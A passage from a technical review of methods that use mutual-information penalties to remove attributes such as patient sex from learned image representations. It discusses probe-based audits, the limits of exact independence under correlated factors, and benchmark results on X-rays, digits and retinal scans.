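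Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with race and sentiment correlated in the training data, which is closer to the X-ray problem. The adversary reduced the probe's accuracy on balanced data from 73.5 to 60.6 per cent. Larger adversaries did worse, leaving the probe's accuracy between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent. This would happen if larger adversaries readjusted more slowly, but Elazar and Goldberg did not test that explanation.

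Later audits found the same gap elsewhere. Moyer and colleagues tried to hide sex in representations of US census records, where always guessing the majority sex is right 67.5 per cent of the time. A newly trained three-layer probe predicted sex with 88.8 per cent accuracy from the representation produced by a 2017 adversarial method, although the adversary trained with the encoder had predicted it poorly. The probe's accuracy was 88.2 per cent on Louizos and colleagues' fair autoencoder. Using logistic regression, as Louizos and colleagues had, Moyer and colleagues could reproduce the much better result reported earlier, so how well the autoencoder appeared to hide sex depended on the probe.

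*A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2023) cites another case from 2018 and measures leakage only with adversaries trained from scratch. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), Paul, Ferrari and colleagues used an adversary to remove sample attributes from a network that predicts the age of mice from gene activity. The adversary's signal fell during training, but a separate logistic regression still recovered the attributes. Paul and colleagues blame the adversary's limited capacity and the attributes' correlation with age.

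Most of these audits concern adversaries that predict an attribute, so they are only indirect evidence about MINE. Ragonesi and colleagues used MINE, but they judged the removal by MINE's own estimate and by accuracy on unbiased test images, and did not train a new probe to check it.

### Penalties that avoid the contest

One way to prevent the lag is to choose critics from a family simple enough to solve exactly. *Sliced Mutual Information* (2021) proposed projecting each high-dimensional variable onto random lines and averaging the MI between the resulting single numbers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Infomin Learning*, turned this idea into a penalty:

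1. Draw 200 random directions for each of the two variables and project the data onto them.
2. Squash every projection into the range from −1 to 1 and take its powers up to the third.
3. Find the weighted sum of these numbers on each side that gives the highest correlation between the two sides. A single matrix decomposition solves this.
4. Hold the weights fixed and update the encoder to lower the correlation.

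The critic is then the best in its family before every encoder step, at least on the several thousand examples used to fit it. Drawing new random directions in each round also stops the encoder from adapting to a fixed set. A correlation of zero would imply independence if the method could use every direction and every function, but it does not with 200 directions and cubic polynomials. For example, a code in which men and women alternate in narrow stripes across z1 would have almost no effect on the penalty.

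Chen and colleagues checked the results by training two neural networks to find the transformations of the representation and the attribute that correlate most strongly. This maximal correlation is 0 when the representation and the attribute are independent, and 1 when some function of the representation exactly matches a function of the attribute. They gave the neural critics about as much time per step as the sliced method.

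| Penalty | Census tracts: correlation with share of women | Adult census: correlation with race | Drawn shapes: accuracy for shape (%) | Faces: accuracy for expression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.94 | 98 | 91 |
| Distance correlation | 0.47 | 0.71 | 76 | 71 |
| Discriminator on shuffled pairs | 0.27 | 0.36 | 54 | 76 |
| vCLUB | 0.16 | 0.26 | 48 | 68 |
| Sliced | 0.07 | 0.08 | 32 | 51 |
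| Complete removal | 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |

On the two census datasets, the sliced penalty worsened the measure of task performance by at most 0.01. On the images, where the task was to reconstruct the picture, it raised the error from 0.37 to 0.50 for shapes and from 1.81 to 2.15 for faces. The discriminator gave slightly lower errors, 0.49 and 1.99, but left much more information behind.

The equal time budget favours the sliced method, which needs no training. In a separate test of how well each method detects dependence, the discriminator was the most powerful, but it took 30 seconds to train, while the sliced method took 0.14 seconds. The table therefore shows how neural critics perform after brief training, as in most penalised networks, rather than the best they can achieve.

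Chen and colleagues also penalised the dependence between two subspaces, one for content and one for the dataset an image came from. For plain and coloured digits, the sliced penalty left a maximal correlation of 0.06, against 0.64 for the discriminator and 0.49 for vCLUB. Accuracy on the coloured digits, whose labels the network had not seen, was 98.5 per cent with the sliced penalty, 80.1 per cent with the discriminator and 93.8 per cent with vCLUB. For two sets of photographs, the sliced penalty left a correlation of 0.08, against 0.39 for the discriminator, but accuracy was only 1.5 points higher, so more complete removal does not bring a proportional gain on new data.

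Moyer and colleagues use an upper bound with no adversary:

I(z; y2) ≤ E[ D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ q(z) ) ] − H(x | y2) − E[ ln p(x | z, y2) ].

Here q(z | x) is an encoder that adds Gaussian noise, and p is a decoder that reconstructs the image x from z and the attribute y2. The first term penalises all information about x in z. The last term falls when z holds information that helps the decoder, which offsets the penalty. Since the decoder already receives y2, storing y2 in z adds to the first term without reducing the last. A poor decoder only loosens the bound, so unlike vCLUB, the bound remains an upper bound throughout training. However, it includes H(x | y2), a constant fixed by the data whose value is unknown, so it can serve as a penalty but not as a measurement.

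On the census records, this method reduced the probe's accuracy for sex to 77.6 per cent, about 11 points below the two earlier methods, with the same or better accuracy on the main task. That is still 10 points above the accuracy of always guessing the majority sex. On a second dataset, with only 1,000 records, its results were barely different from the fair autoencoder's. The method also needs a decoder that can reconstruct the input, and it must compare every pair of examples in the batch. Ragonesi and colleagues doubt that training such a decoder is practical with large image networks.

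Invariance can be lost during training even when the method has no critic that could fall behind. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) used HSIC, a kernel measure that needs no critic, on digits whose colour predicted their class. The network first reached up to 95 per cent accuracy whatever the colours, but began to use colour as training continued, so an audit of one checkpoint is weak evidence about a later one. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the training colours scored 100 per cent on those colours, but 34 per cent when the colours were reassigned to other digits. A better checkpoint scored about 96 per cent on both, but Galstyan and colleagues could identify it only by using test images in new colours.

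### The case against probes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a representation encodes the unwanted attribute. For example, a probe trained to predict sex may rely on features of the diagnosis if sex and diagnosis are correlated. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the features for sex are enough to predict it.

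For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes fluid and the second encodes sex. Two men lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two women at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second coordinate alone separates men from women, with the closest patients at distance 1 from the boundary. A boundary that weights both coordinates equally puts every patient at distance √2. Training for the widest margin therefore produces a probe for sex that also uses fluid, even though using fluid corrects no errors.

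The correlation between the task label and the unwanted cue also sets a floor for probe accuracy. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted cue was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy only to about the accuracy of predicting the cue from the task label. For the X-rays in the opening table, this floor is 95 per cent, because a perfect diagnosis predicts sex that well. A probe at this floor may be using only the diagnosis, or leftover information about sex as well. Kumar and colleagues also construct two encoders, one that uses the unwanted features and one that does not, on which an adversary has exactly the same accuracy.

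Against Elazar and Goldberg specifically, they object that a recoverable attribute need not influence the final classifier. They propose measuring its influence instead, with a spuriousness score

ψ = | 1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority) |.

The minority is the examples that break the correlation, such as women with effusion and men without it. Acc is the tested classifier's accuracy on the minority, and Acc* is that of a clean classifier, trained on data where the attribute does not vary, for example on women only. If the clean classifier gets 80 per cent of the minority right and the tested one 60 per cent, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. On two Twitter datasets, adversarial removal hardly lowered this score. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial removal to a clean classifier, it made the classifier start using the attribute.

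The task label raises the floor on a probe's accuracy only if it predicts the attribute in the probe's own data. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probe on balanced data, where the task label is uninformative about race, and it still beat chance. The probe may have used features with little causal connection to race, but a penalty on mutual information applies to any information about the attribute, whatever its origin.

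The objection that the classifier may not use the attribute is harder to dismiss, since a probe cannot show whether it does. But Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under a spurious correlation, the main classifier will use leftover features of the attribute even if it could reach perfect accuracy without them. Information that one classifier ignores may therefore matter once someone trains another on the same representation. The spuriousness score and the probe measure different risks, and a weakness of the score is that it depends on how well the clean classifier was trained.

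### What a sound audit would report

A probe's failure to beat chance is informative only if the probe could have detected remaining information, so an audit needs more than one kind of probe. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) train both logistic regression and a small neural network for each attack and use validation data to choose between them. They put all of a patient's images on the same side of every split, and keep the data used to remove the attribute separate from the data used to train the probes. This separation matters because some removal methods make a linear probe score exactly 50 on the data used for removal, so that score isn't evidence that the attribute is gone. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tests for speaker identity on unseen utterances and repeats each experiment over several random splits to show how much the results vary by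 chance.

The audit should also state how the label and attribute were related in the probe's data. As a reference, He and colleagues calculate how well the label alone predicts the attribute. If the share of patients with the diagnosis differs by β between the two attribute groups, the reference AUROC is 50 + 50|β|. For sex and effusion in the opening table, β is 0.90 and the reference is 95. In a New Zealand collection of chest X-rays, where the label is a collapsed lung and the attribute is a chest tube, β is about 0.77 and the reference is about 89.

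An AUROC above the reference proves that the representation reveals more than the diagnosis does, but an AUROC below it does not rule out a leak. On the New Zealand images, a linear removal method brought the attack below the reference, but probes could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. With β at 0.77, pairs of patients with the same diagnosis make up at most 23 per cent of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC, so a leak among them barely affects it. He and colleagues therefore compute the AUROC within each diagnosis and give the probe the diagnosis as an input.

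Balancing the data also removes the label's contribution, but it uses up rare cases. The rare cells of the opening table hold 546 images each, so a balanced subset has at most 2,184 images across the four cells. If half are used for testing, the accuracy of a probe at chance has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the audit could easily miss a leak of 2 or 3 points.

Finally, the same probes should run on an encoder trained without the penalty, because probe accuracy can be near chance even without it. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) gives an example from an audit of vectors exported from a language model that summarises text. On a balanced test with five racial groups, where chance is 20 per cent, logistic regression reached 21.4 per cent and a neural probe 21.6 per cent before any removal. If the audit had covered only a treated version, 21 per cent would have looked like successful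 removal, even though there was almost nothing for the probes to find beforehand.

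## What exact independence does when the true factors are correlated

If estimation were perfect and training could bring the mutual information (MI) between the two subspaces to exactly zero, the result would be harmful in the X-ray example, because effusion and sex are correlated in the training data. A task subspace that records the diagnosis faithfully also carries information about sex, and exact independence rules out such a subspace.

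### Independent subspaces cannot both hold correlated factors

Funke and colleagues state the conflict as a proposition. If I(y1; y2) > 0 and I(z1; z2) = 0, then I(zk; yk) < H(yk) for at least one k, so at least one subspace fails to determine its own factor. Their proof uses several higher-order information terms, but for discrete labels a shorter one is enough:

1. Suppose that z1 determines y1 and z2 determines y2.
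2. Then y1 is a function of z1, and y2 is a function of z2.
3. Functions of independent variables are independent. If z1 and z2 are independent, y1 and y2 must be too.
4. But y1 and y2 share information, so the supposition is false.

The argument holds for any network, any estimator and any amount of data. The loss also has a minimum size, because the chain rule for mutual information gives

H(y1 | z1) + H(y2 | z2) ≥ I(y1; y2) − I(z1; z2).

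The left side is the label information missing from the subspaces. Sex and diagnosis share 0.495 nats, so independent subspaces must lack at least that much in total. The proposition does not determine which subspace loses it. z1 can keep the information about diagnosis if z2 stops encoding sex, but loses some of it if z2 still encodes sex.

A light penalty avoids the conflict. In the objective ½[CE + CE] + λI, the two cross-entropies add up to at least 0.495 − I, so the total loss is at least ½(0.495 − I) + λI. For λ below ½, the lowest possible loss is 0.495λ, and the encoder with exactly the diagnosis in z1 and exactly the sex in z2 attains it. An encoder that also copied sex into z1 would have an MI of 0.693 and a higher loss. With exact estimation and labels that the image fully determines, minimising the loss with λ below ½ therefore gives the right encoder, although the MI never reaches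 zero. Above ½ this argument fails, and above 0.70 even a constant z1 has a lower loss than the right encoder. Fay and colleagues used λ = 1.5 in MIMM-X, but they also rescaled the classification losses, so their value is not directly comparable with these thresholds.

### A ceiling of 55 per cent in training

The following calculation of the loss of accuracy for the X-ray table is original, although its first step is a special case of a published theorem. Half the patients are men, half have effusion, and 95 per cent follow the pattern "men have effusion, women do not". If a classifier's predictions are independent of sex, they match the pattern for half the patients. A correct prediction either matches the pattern or concerns one of the 5 per cent of patients who break it, so training accuracy is at most 50 + 5 = 55 per cent.

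To reach that ceiling, the classifier must be right about every patient who breaks the pattern. Independence then fixes its average accuracy on the other patients at 1/1.9, or 52.6 per cent. Its accuracy on any test set depends only on the mix of the two kinds of patient:

| Data | Patients who follow the pattern (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 95 | 55.0 |
| Balanced | 50 | 76.3 |
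| Inverted | 5 | 97.6 |

The classifier has over-corrected for sex. On balanced data, where half of each sex has effusion, it would diagnose effusion in 74 per cent of women and 26 per cent of men. Its predictions are independent of sex only in the training mix, where the over-correction exactly offsets the higher rate of effusion among men. A developer who tested only on inverted data would see 98 per cent accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

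The same example shows a gap in a proof in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). One lemma states that a representation independent of a sensitive attribute can depend only on the features that the disease causes. The proof omits the case in which two dependences on sex cancel. The classifier at the ceiling is independent of sex because it uses sex to offset the link between fluid and sex. A classifier that used only the fluid would be independent of sex only if it ignored the fluid too. Jones and colleagues use the lemma to conclude that removing sensitive information cannot help when test data match the training data. That conclusion still holds here, because any classifier that diagnoses accurately in the training mix makes predictions correlated with sex.

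Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general form of the ceiling. If predictions are independent of group membership, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. Here that difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so with groups of equal size the average error is at least 45 per cent. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the bound for the worse-off group, whose error must be at least half the difference.

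The bound loosens only gradually when independence is approximate. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels minus the difference between their rates of positive predictions. If positive labels are 90 percentage points more common among men than women, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy in both groups must give positive predictions to men at least 70 points more often. Exact independence would limit accuracy to 55 per cent. If a penalised network is more than 55 per cent accurate on data like the training data, as several published networks appear to be, its predictions depend on sex, whatever its MI estimate.

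When the correlation is weak, the bound matters much less. In the census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women had high incomes. Their strongest adversary reduced the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of their error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. The bound requires a sum of only 0.169, so most of that error has other causes.

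### The same conflict in a linear model

Funke and colleagues also work out a case with continuous factors, with exact formulas for all the quantities. Two Gaussian factors, s1 and s2, have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in training. The model receives each factor with independent noise added, x1 = s1 + n1 and x2 = s2 + n2, and computes z1 and z2 as weighted sums of x1 and x2. It estimates s1 from z1 alone and s2 from z2 alone. The paper's text gives the noise variance as 0.01, but the printed weights and percentages match a variance of 0.1, which the calculations below use.

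The table gives the percentage of the factors' variance that the estimates explain. Funke and colleagues report the first two columns of results, and the last follows from the same formulas.

| Constraint | Weights for estimating s1 | Training, correlation 0.8 | Test, correlation 0 | Test, correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81x1 + 0.14x2 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| MI = 0 | 1.07x1 − 0.46x2 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 60.1 |
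| Conditional MI = 0 | 0.91x1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

Without a constraint, the best estimate of s1 uses x2 as well as x1, because x1 is noisy and the factors are correlated. We can find the weights by splitting the data into the sum and difference of the two factors, which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 when scaled to a common length. Noise adds 0.1 to each variance, so the best estimate multiplies the sum by 1.8/1.9 = 0.947 and the difference by 0.2/0.3 = 0.667. The weight on x1 is half the sum of these two numbers, 0.81, and the weight on x2 is half their difference, 0.14. Using x2 improves the estimate while the correlation lasts but makes it worse once the correlation is gone.

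For Gaussian variables, independence means zero correlation. To make z1 and z2 uncorrelated, the model has to subtract part of x2 from x1, and the estimate loses 22 percentage points in training. It does no better at test, because the subtraction is fitted to the training correlation, as the borrowing was. Even without noise, estimates with the MI forced to zero would explain only 80 per cent of the variance in training and 44 per cent at a correlation of 0, whereas ordinary regression would recover both factors exactly at any correlation.

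The third row constrains the conditional mutual information (CMI) instead, given s1 and also given s2. Write z1 = a1x1 + b1x2 and z2 = a2x1 + b2x2. Once s1 is known, x1 varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1, and x2 has variance 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46. The two conditions are therefore

0.1a1a2 + 0.46b1b2 = 0 (given s1),

0.46a1a2 + 0.1b1b2 = 0 (given s2).

Both conditions hold only if a1a2 and b1b2 are zero. Each subspace must then use only one observation, unless one subspace is constant, and training for accuracy matches each observation to its own factor. The resulting estimate is one percentage point less accurate in training than one that also uses the other observation, but its accuracy is the same at every correlation. Funke and colleagues print a weight of 1 for this row, which would explain 90.0 per cent. Their figure of 90.9 per cent requires a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

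The row with zero MI scores poorly in the last column only because its estimates are too large. Their squared correlation with the true factor is 0.907, almost the same as the conditional solution's 0.909. A score that ignores scale, as AUROC does, could therefore make over-correction look like success on inverted data here too.

### Why conditioning on a true factor removes the conflict

The encoder with the diagnosis in z1 and the sex in z2 classifies perfectly. The CMI between z1 and z2 given the diagnosis is zero, because z1 is constant among patients with the same diagnosis. The conditional penalty applies only to dependence beyond what the correlation between diagnosis and sex creates.

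If the encoder also copies sex into z1, the task subspace, the CMI given the diagnosis rises to H(y2 | y1), about 0.198 nats, and so detects the leak. The CMI given sex is zero, because z2 contains only sex and is constant once sex is fixed. Conditioning on sex would instead detect a leak of the diagnosis into z2, the nuisance subspace.

Conditional independence also explains why accuracy should stay the same when the correlation changes. If predictions are independent of sex given the diagnosis, the classifier is equally accurate for men and women with effusion, and the same holds for those without it. Changing the proportion of men within each diagnosis then does not change overall accuracy. The classifier at the 55 per cent ceiling lacks this property, because it is always right for women with effusion but right for only about half the men with it.

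Galstyan and colleagues explicitly state the assumptions behind this argument. The share of patients with each label and the distribution of images for each combination of label and nuisance attribute must stay the same. Only the link between label and attribute may change. A change in the share of patients with effusion is fairly harmless, since it only reweights two stable accuracies. But a new scanner that changes how men with effusion look in an X-ray could alter the accuracies themselves.

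Galstyan and colleagues' coloured digits are an extreme case of the conflict. Each training colour belongs to a single digit, so a representation exactly independent of colour would contain nothing about the digit, and its accuracy would be at chance. They trained with a kernel penalty of finite weight, in an unconditional version and in one that targets I(z; c | y), where c is the colour. The unconditional version took up to 30 passes through the data to exceed 90 per cent accuracy, while the conditional version began to improve at once. Both eventually did well on all the test colours before overfitting. The unconditional version could do well only because its penalty never enforced independence.

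The conditional penalty depends on the rare cases. A batch of 50 X-rays contains about 25 from patients with effusion, of whom on average 1.25 are women. About 28 per cent of such groups of 25 contain no women, so they provide no evidence about whether z1 reveals sex among patients with effusion.

For correlated factors, Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, propose requiring only independent support, which means that the set of possible values of one feature does not depend on the value of another. All four combinations of sex and diagnosis occur in the X-ray table, so the right encoder meets this requirement despite the correlation. An encoder that copied sex into z1 would violate it, because a z1 that indicates a man could never occur with a z2 that indicates a woman. But the criterion does not depend on how often each combination occurs. If an encoder adds Gaussian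 noise to its outputs, every combination becomes possible, and even a strong leak would pass.

### Which independence the data justify

Conditioning on the label is not always right, because the appropriate constraint depends on how the correlation arose. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute such as sex if its output for each patient would have been the same had the patient's sex been different and all else equal. This cannot be observed directly, so they derive conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. They distinguish correlations that arise because the label and attribute share a cause from those that arise through selection, where both affect which cases enter the dataset.

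| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Independence given the label |
| The features cause the label, and a common cause links label and attribute | Unconditional independence |
| The features cause the label, and selection links label and attribute | Independence given the label, if the link is purely spurious |

"Purely spurious" means that the attribute and the features it does not affect together contain all of the input's information about the label.

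In the X-ray example, the first row seems to apply if the label is the disease itself, because fluid in the chest causes the white area in the image. But the label may be something else. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025), for example, a language model derives disease labels from radiology reports. If the label is a person's reading of the image, the image causes the label, which is how Wang and Jordan model annotated images. This makes little difference for the X-ray table, because Müller and colleagues created the correlation by choosing which images to keep. The third row therefore applies, and the answer is still to condition on the label, if the link is purely spurious and has no common cause.

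The opposite choice could be right for a correlation that nobody planted. Suppose that fluid is equally common in men and women, but one hospital treats mostly men and labels borderline images as effusion more readily. The label is then correlated with sex, but the fluid is not. A predictor based on fluid alone is independent of sex, so requiring unconditional independence removes nothing that the image could legitimately provide. Conditioning on the label would be a mistake, because men labelled with effusion have less fluid on average than women with the same label, and the penalty would push the encoder to remove that difference. Funke and colleagues' proposition still holds, since z1 cannot determine the label, but the part of the label that z1 misses comes from the hospital's policy.

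So the choice depends on whether the disease itself or only its label is correlated with the nuisance attribute. Jones and colleagues call the first a prevalence disparity and the second an annotation disparity. They add a third, a presentation disparity, in which the disease looks different in the two groups, for instance because doctors diagnose women later, when their effusions are larger. In that case the size of the effusion depends on sex even among patients with the same diagnosis, and neither form of independence fits. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties discard more information than necessary if a common cause links the attribute to features that it does not affect.

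Even the right constraint is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Suppose a classifier's output flips with the patient's sex and also with a marker that appears on a random half of the images. The output has the same distribution for men and women, yet changing a patient's sex would change every prediction. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best truly invariant predictor in training remains the best invariant predictor after the spurious link changes, provided the causal relations and the frequency of the label stay fixed. In the common-cause case, the proof also assumes that the link is purely spurious and that the common cause's effect simply adds to that of the features. A predictor that uses sex-related features may still do better than the best invariant predictor if some of those features are useful in every environment.

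Experiments mostly support matching the penalty to the causal structure. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to detect from a review whether the product was in a clothing category, with sentiment as the nuisance attribute. The product influences the text, so the theory favours conditioning the penalty on the label. The unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives, while the conditional one made it less sensitive. They also trained a model to predict how helpful readers found a review. In that task the text influences the label, and the experimenters simulated a common cause. The unconditional penalty gave the best accuracy under shift.

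In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) compared four constraints using photographs of toys whose lighting depended on the category of toy. The toys also differed between training environments, so under the theory, the constraint should condition on both category and environment.

| Constraint on the representation | Accuracy in a new environment (%) |
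|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7 |
| Independent given the environment | 76.2 |
| Independent given the category | 79.7 |
| Independent given both | 85.4 |

Even the wrong constraints beat ordinary training, but Kaur and colleagues chose the settings using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer would not have. When they increased the weight of a wrong constraint, accuracy fell below 40 per cent, while the right constraint was not this sensitive to its weight.

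Jones and colleagues' results on medical images are harder to reconcile with the theory. They created each kind of disparity in turn and compared adversarial removal with ordinary training, testing both on unbiased data. Removal helped only with presentation disparities, and only when the attribute was easy to recognise. They simulated these disparities by blurring images of half the patients with the disease in one group. Removal brought little benefit with annotation disparities, where unconditional independence should be appropriate. A version that conditioned on the label showed the same pattern, even though prevalence disparities should favour it. Choosing the right kind of independence may therefore help little if the adversary enforces it poorly or if ordinary training barely relies on the attribute.

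Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every way a label and an attribute can be linked. They also show that observed data cannot in general be used to tell whether the label causes the attribute or the two are linked by a common cause or by selection. Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal models can fit the same dataset equally well. A table of sex and diagnosis can be the same whether men have more effusions or the hospital labels effusions more readily on men's X-rays. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would need outside evidence, such as a second reading of some of the images by radiologists who all apply the same threshold.

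## Training experiments with planted correlations

In these experiments the origin of the correlation is known, because the experimenter created it by choosing or altering the training images. For this kind of selection, the theory favours making the parts of the representation independent given the label. The main experiments on medical images nevertheless penalise unconditional mutual information (MI). Reducing that MI to zero would ruin the classifier, but the penalised networks mostly perform well, so training must not have made the parts exactly independent.

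### Three image collections at 95 per cent

Müller and Berens compared ten training methods on three collections of images. In Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the nuisance attribute is whether the strokes are thin or thick. In CheXpert, the task is to detect pleural effusion, and the attribute is the patient's sex. In the third collection, optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina, the task is to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. Müller and Berens created the attribute for these scans with a filter that suppresses a narrow band of fine detail. In all three training sets, 95 per cent of the images follow the planted pattern, and each label is split about evenly.

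They trained every method five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the training data for validation. They tested the networks on the collection's original test set, on a balanced set and on an inverted set in which only 5 per cent of the images follow the pattern. The results on the original test sets add little to those on the balanced ones. On the X-rays, every method's scores on the original and balanced sets agree to the nearest point. The original retinal test set contains no filtered images, and every method scores 98 or 99 on it.

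The table gives the mean AUROC on the balanced and the inverted test, in that order.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95 / 88 | 79 / 46 | 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 97 | 88 / 84 | 96 / 90 |
| Adversary | 97 / 96 | 83 / 64 | 97 / 93 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 97 / 96 | 85 / 72 | 97 / 92 |
| Distance correlation | 96 / 92 | 79 / 49 | 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 / 98 | 88 / 85 | 99 / 98 |
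| MINE | 96 / 98 | 88 / 85 | 97 / 97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 96 / 97 | 86 / 84 | 98 / 97 |
| MMD | 96 / 91 | 74 / 49 | 94 / 82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 / 97 | 82 / 77 | 97 / 93 |

MINE is the only penalty that works well on all three collections on its own. On the inverted X-rays it raises the AUROC from 46 to 85, while distance correlation reaches only 49 and the adversary 64. But rebalancing, which repeats the rare images instead of adding a penalty, reaches 84. The standard deviation over the five runs is 3 points for MINE and 5 for rebalancing, so the one-point difference on the X-rays is no reason to prefer either method.

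Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a penalty. The evidence comes mostly from the retinal scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raises the inverted score from 90 to 98 and shrinks the standard deviation from 9 points to less than 1. That test is small (the original test set has 500 scans from 225 patients) and the cue is artificial. On the digits and the X-rays, the combination beats rebalancing alone by one point. Rebalancing does not clearly improve MINE on any of the three datasets.

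The MMD results are weak evidence about kernel measures of dependence in general, because the term as printed compares the distribution of z1 with that of z2, which does not test whether they are independent. Adding the term to rebalancing lowered the inverted X-ray score from 84 to 77.

Müller and Berens chose the training settings separately for each dataset and method, but did not state which data they used to choose them. If they used any balanced or inverted images, the scores in all ten rows are somewhat optimistic, especially for methods with many settings to adjust, such as MINE. Within each run, they kept the network with the lowest validation loss. This cannot have favoured robust networks, because the validation images share the planted correlation.

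### What the task subspace still contained

Müller and Berens measured leakage with a nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies an image by the labels of the 30 images closest to it in the subspace. They ran it on the balanced test sets, where guessing is right half the time. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy in predicting first the task label and then the nuisance attribute from z1. A perfect method would have a high first number and a second number of 50. The adversarial method does not divide the representation, so its rows give accuracies for predictions from all of z.

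| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87 / 80 | 68 / 85 | 84 / 84 |
| Rebalancing | 86 / 84 | 76 / 67 | 90 / 80 |
| Adversary | 91 / 59 | 74 / 69 | 91 / 76 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 91 / 55 | 77 / 61 | 92 / 65 |
| Distance correlation | 90 / 64 | 71 / 76 | 88 / 77 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 93 / 52 | 80 / 54 | 94 / 55 |
| MINE | 90 / 48 | 80 / 52 | 91 / 53 |
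| MINE + rebalancing | 90 / 52 | 80 / 50 | 94 / 54 |
| MMD | 89 / 72 | 71 / 82 | 87 / 88 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 84 / 98 | 73 / 60 | 85 / 96 |

Here MINE and rebalancing do differ. After rebalancing, the probe still predicts stroke thickness from z1 with 84 per cent accuracy, which is higher than without any remedy, although the classifier scores 97 on inverted digits. MMD with rebalancing also scores 97, but its leakage is 98 per cent. A high score and high leakage can occur together because thickness can lie along the direction of z1 that the linear classifier does not use.

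At least on these tests, a developer who deploys the classifier as trained can ignore this leak. But the subspace trained with MINE is much better for a hospital that shares the representation with others.

Müller and Berens also plotted z1 and found that the points lay almost on a line when they used distance correlation with rebalancing. They consider this a limitation because the network uses only a small part of the available space. It may also explain the low leakage, since the diagnosis takes up the one direction in use and leaves little room for other information. They suggest testing larger subspaces, which would give an encoder more dimensions in which to store the cue.

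### Weaker and stronger correlations

Müller and Berens repeated the comparison with correlations ranging from moderate to 98 per cent, always testing on inverted data. On the digits, no method did much better than ordinary training at correlations up to 85 per cent. At 95 per cent, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points of AUROC. At 98 per cent, MINE, rebalancing and several of the combinations gained 25 to 30 points, while distance correlation and MMD, each used alone, gained about 10. Results on the retinal scans were similar, with gains starting at around 90 per cent and reaching as much as 40 to 50 points at 98 per cent.

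On the X-rays, gains already appeared at correlations between 70 and 85 per cent. Sex was the hardest of the three attributes to recognise, but effusion was also the hardest of the three tasks. This fits the simple model of early training, in which a cue's strength matters only relative to that of the core signal, so even a moderate correlation is useful to the network when the disease is barely visible.

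MINE generally gave the largest gains on the X-rays across this range, with or without rebalancing. The adversary became worse above 90 per cent unless Müller and Berens also rebalanced the data.

These results suggest that any remedy will help little when the correlation in the data is 80 per cent and the target is clearly visible. The penalty looks most valuable in the experiments with the most extreme correlations.

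### The cost of the critic

| Method | Digits (minutes) | X-rays (minutes) | Retinal scans (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Adversary | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 501 | 52 | 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 103 | 23 | 63 |

MINE slowed convergence most on the digits, where it took 4,451 passes through the data, against 97 for ordinary training. On the larger networks for X-rays and retinal scans, it took about 9 and 15 times as long as ordinary training, respectively. The extra time may be acceptable for a single final model, but the designer also has to find a suitable λ, and each value tried requires another full training run.

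Training with the penalties generally converged faster on rebalanced data. This may be because the penalty and the classification loss no longer conflict once the labels are uncorrelated. That cannot be the whole explanation, because training without the penalties also needed fewer passes over the rebalanced data, where repeated images make each pass longer.

### Several nuisance attributes at once

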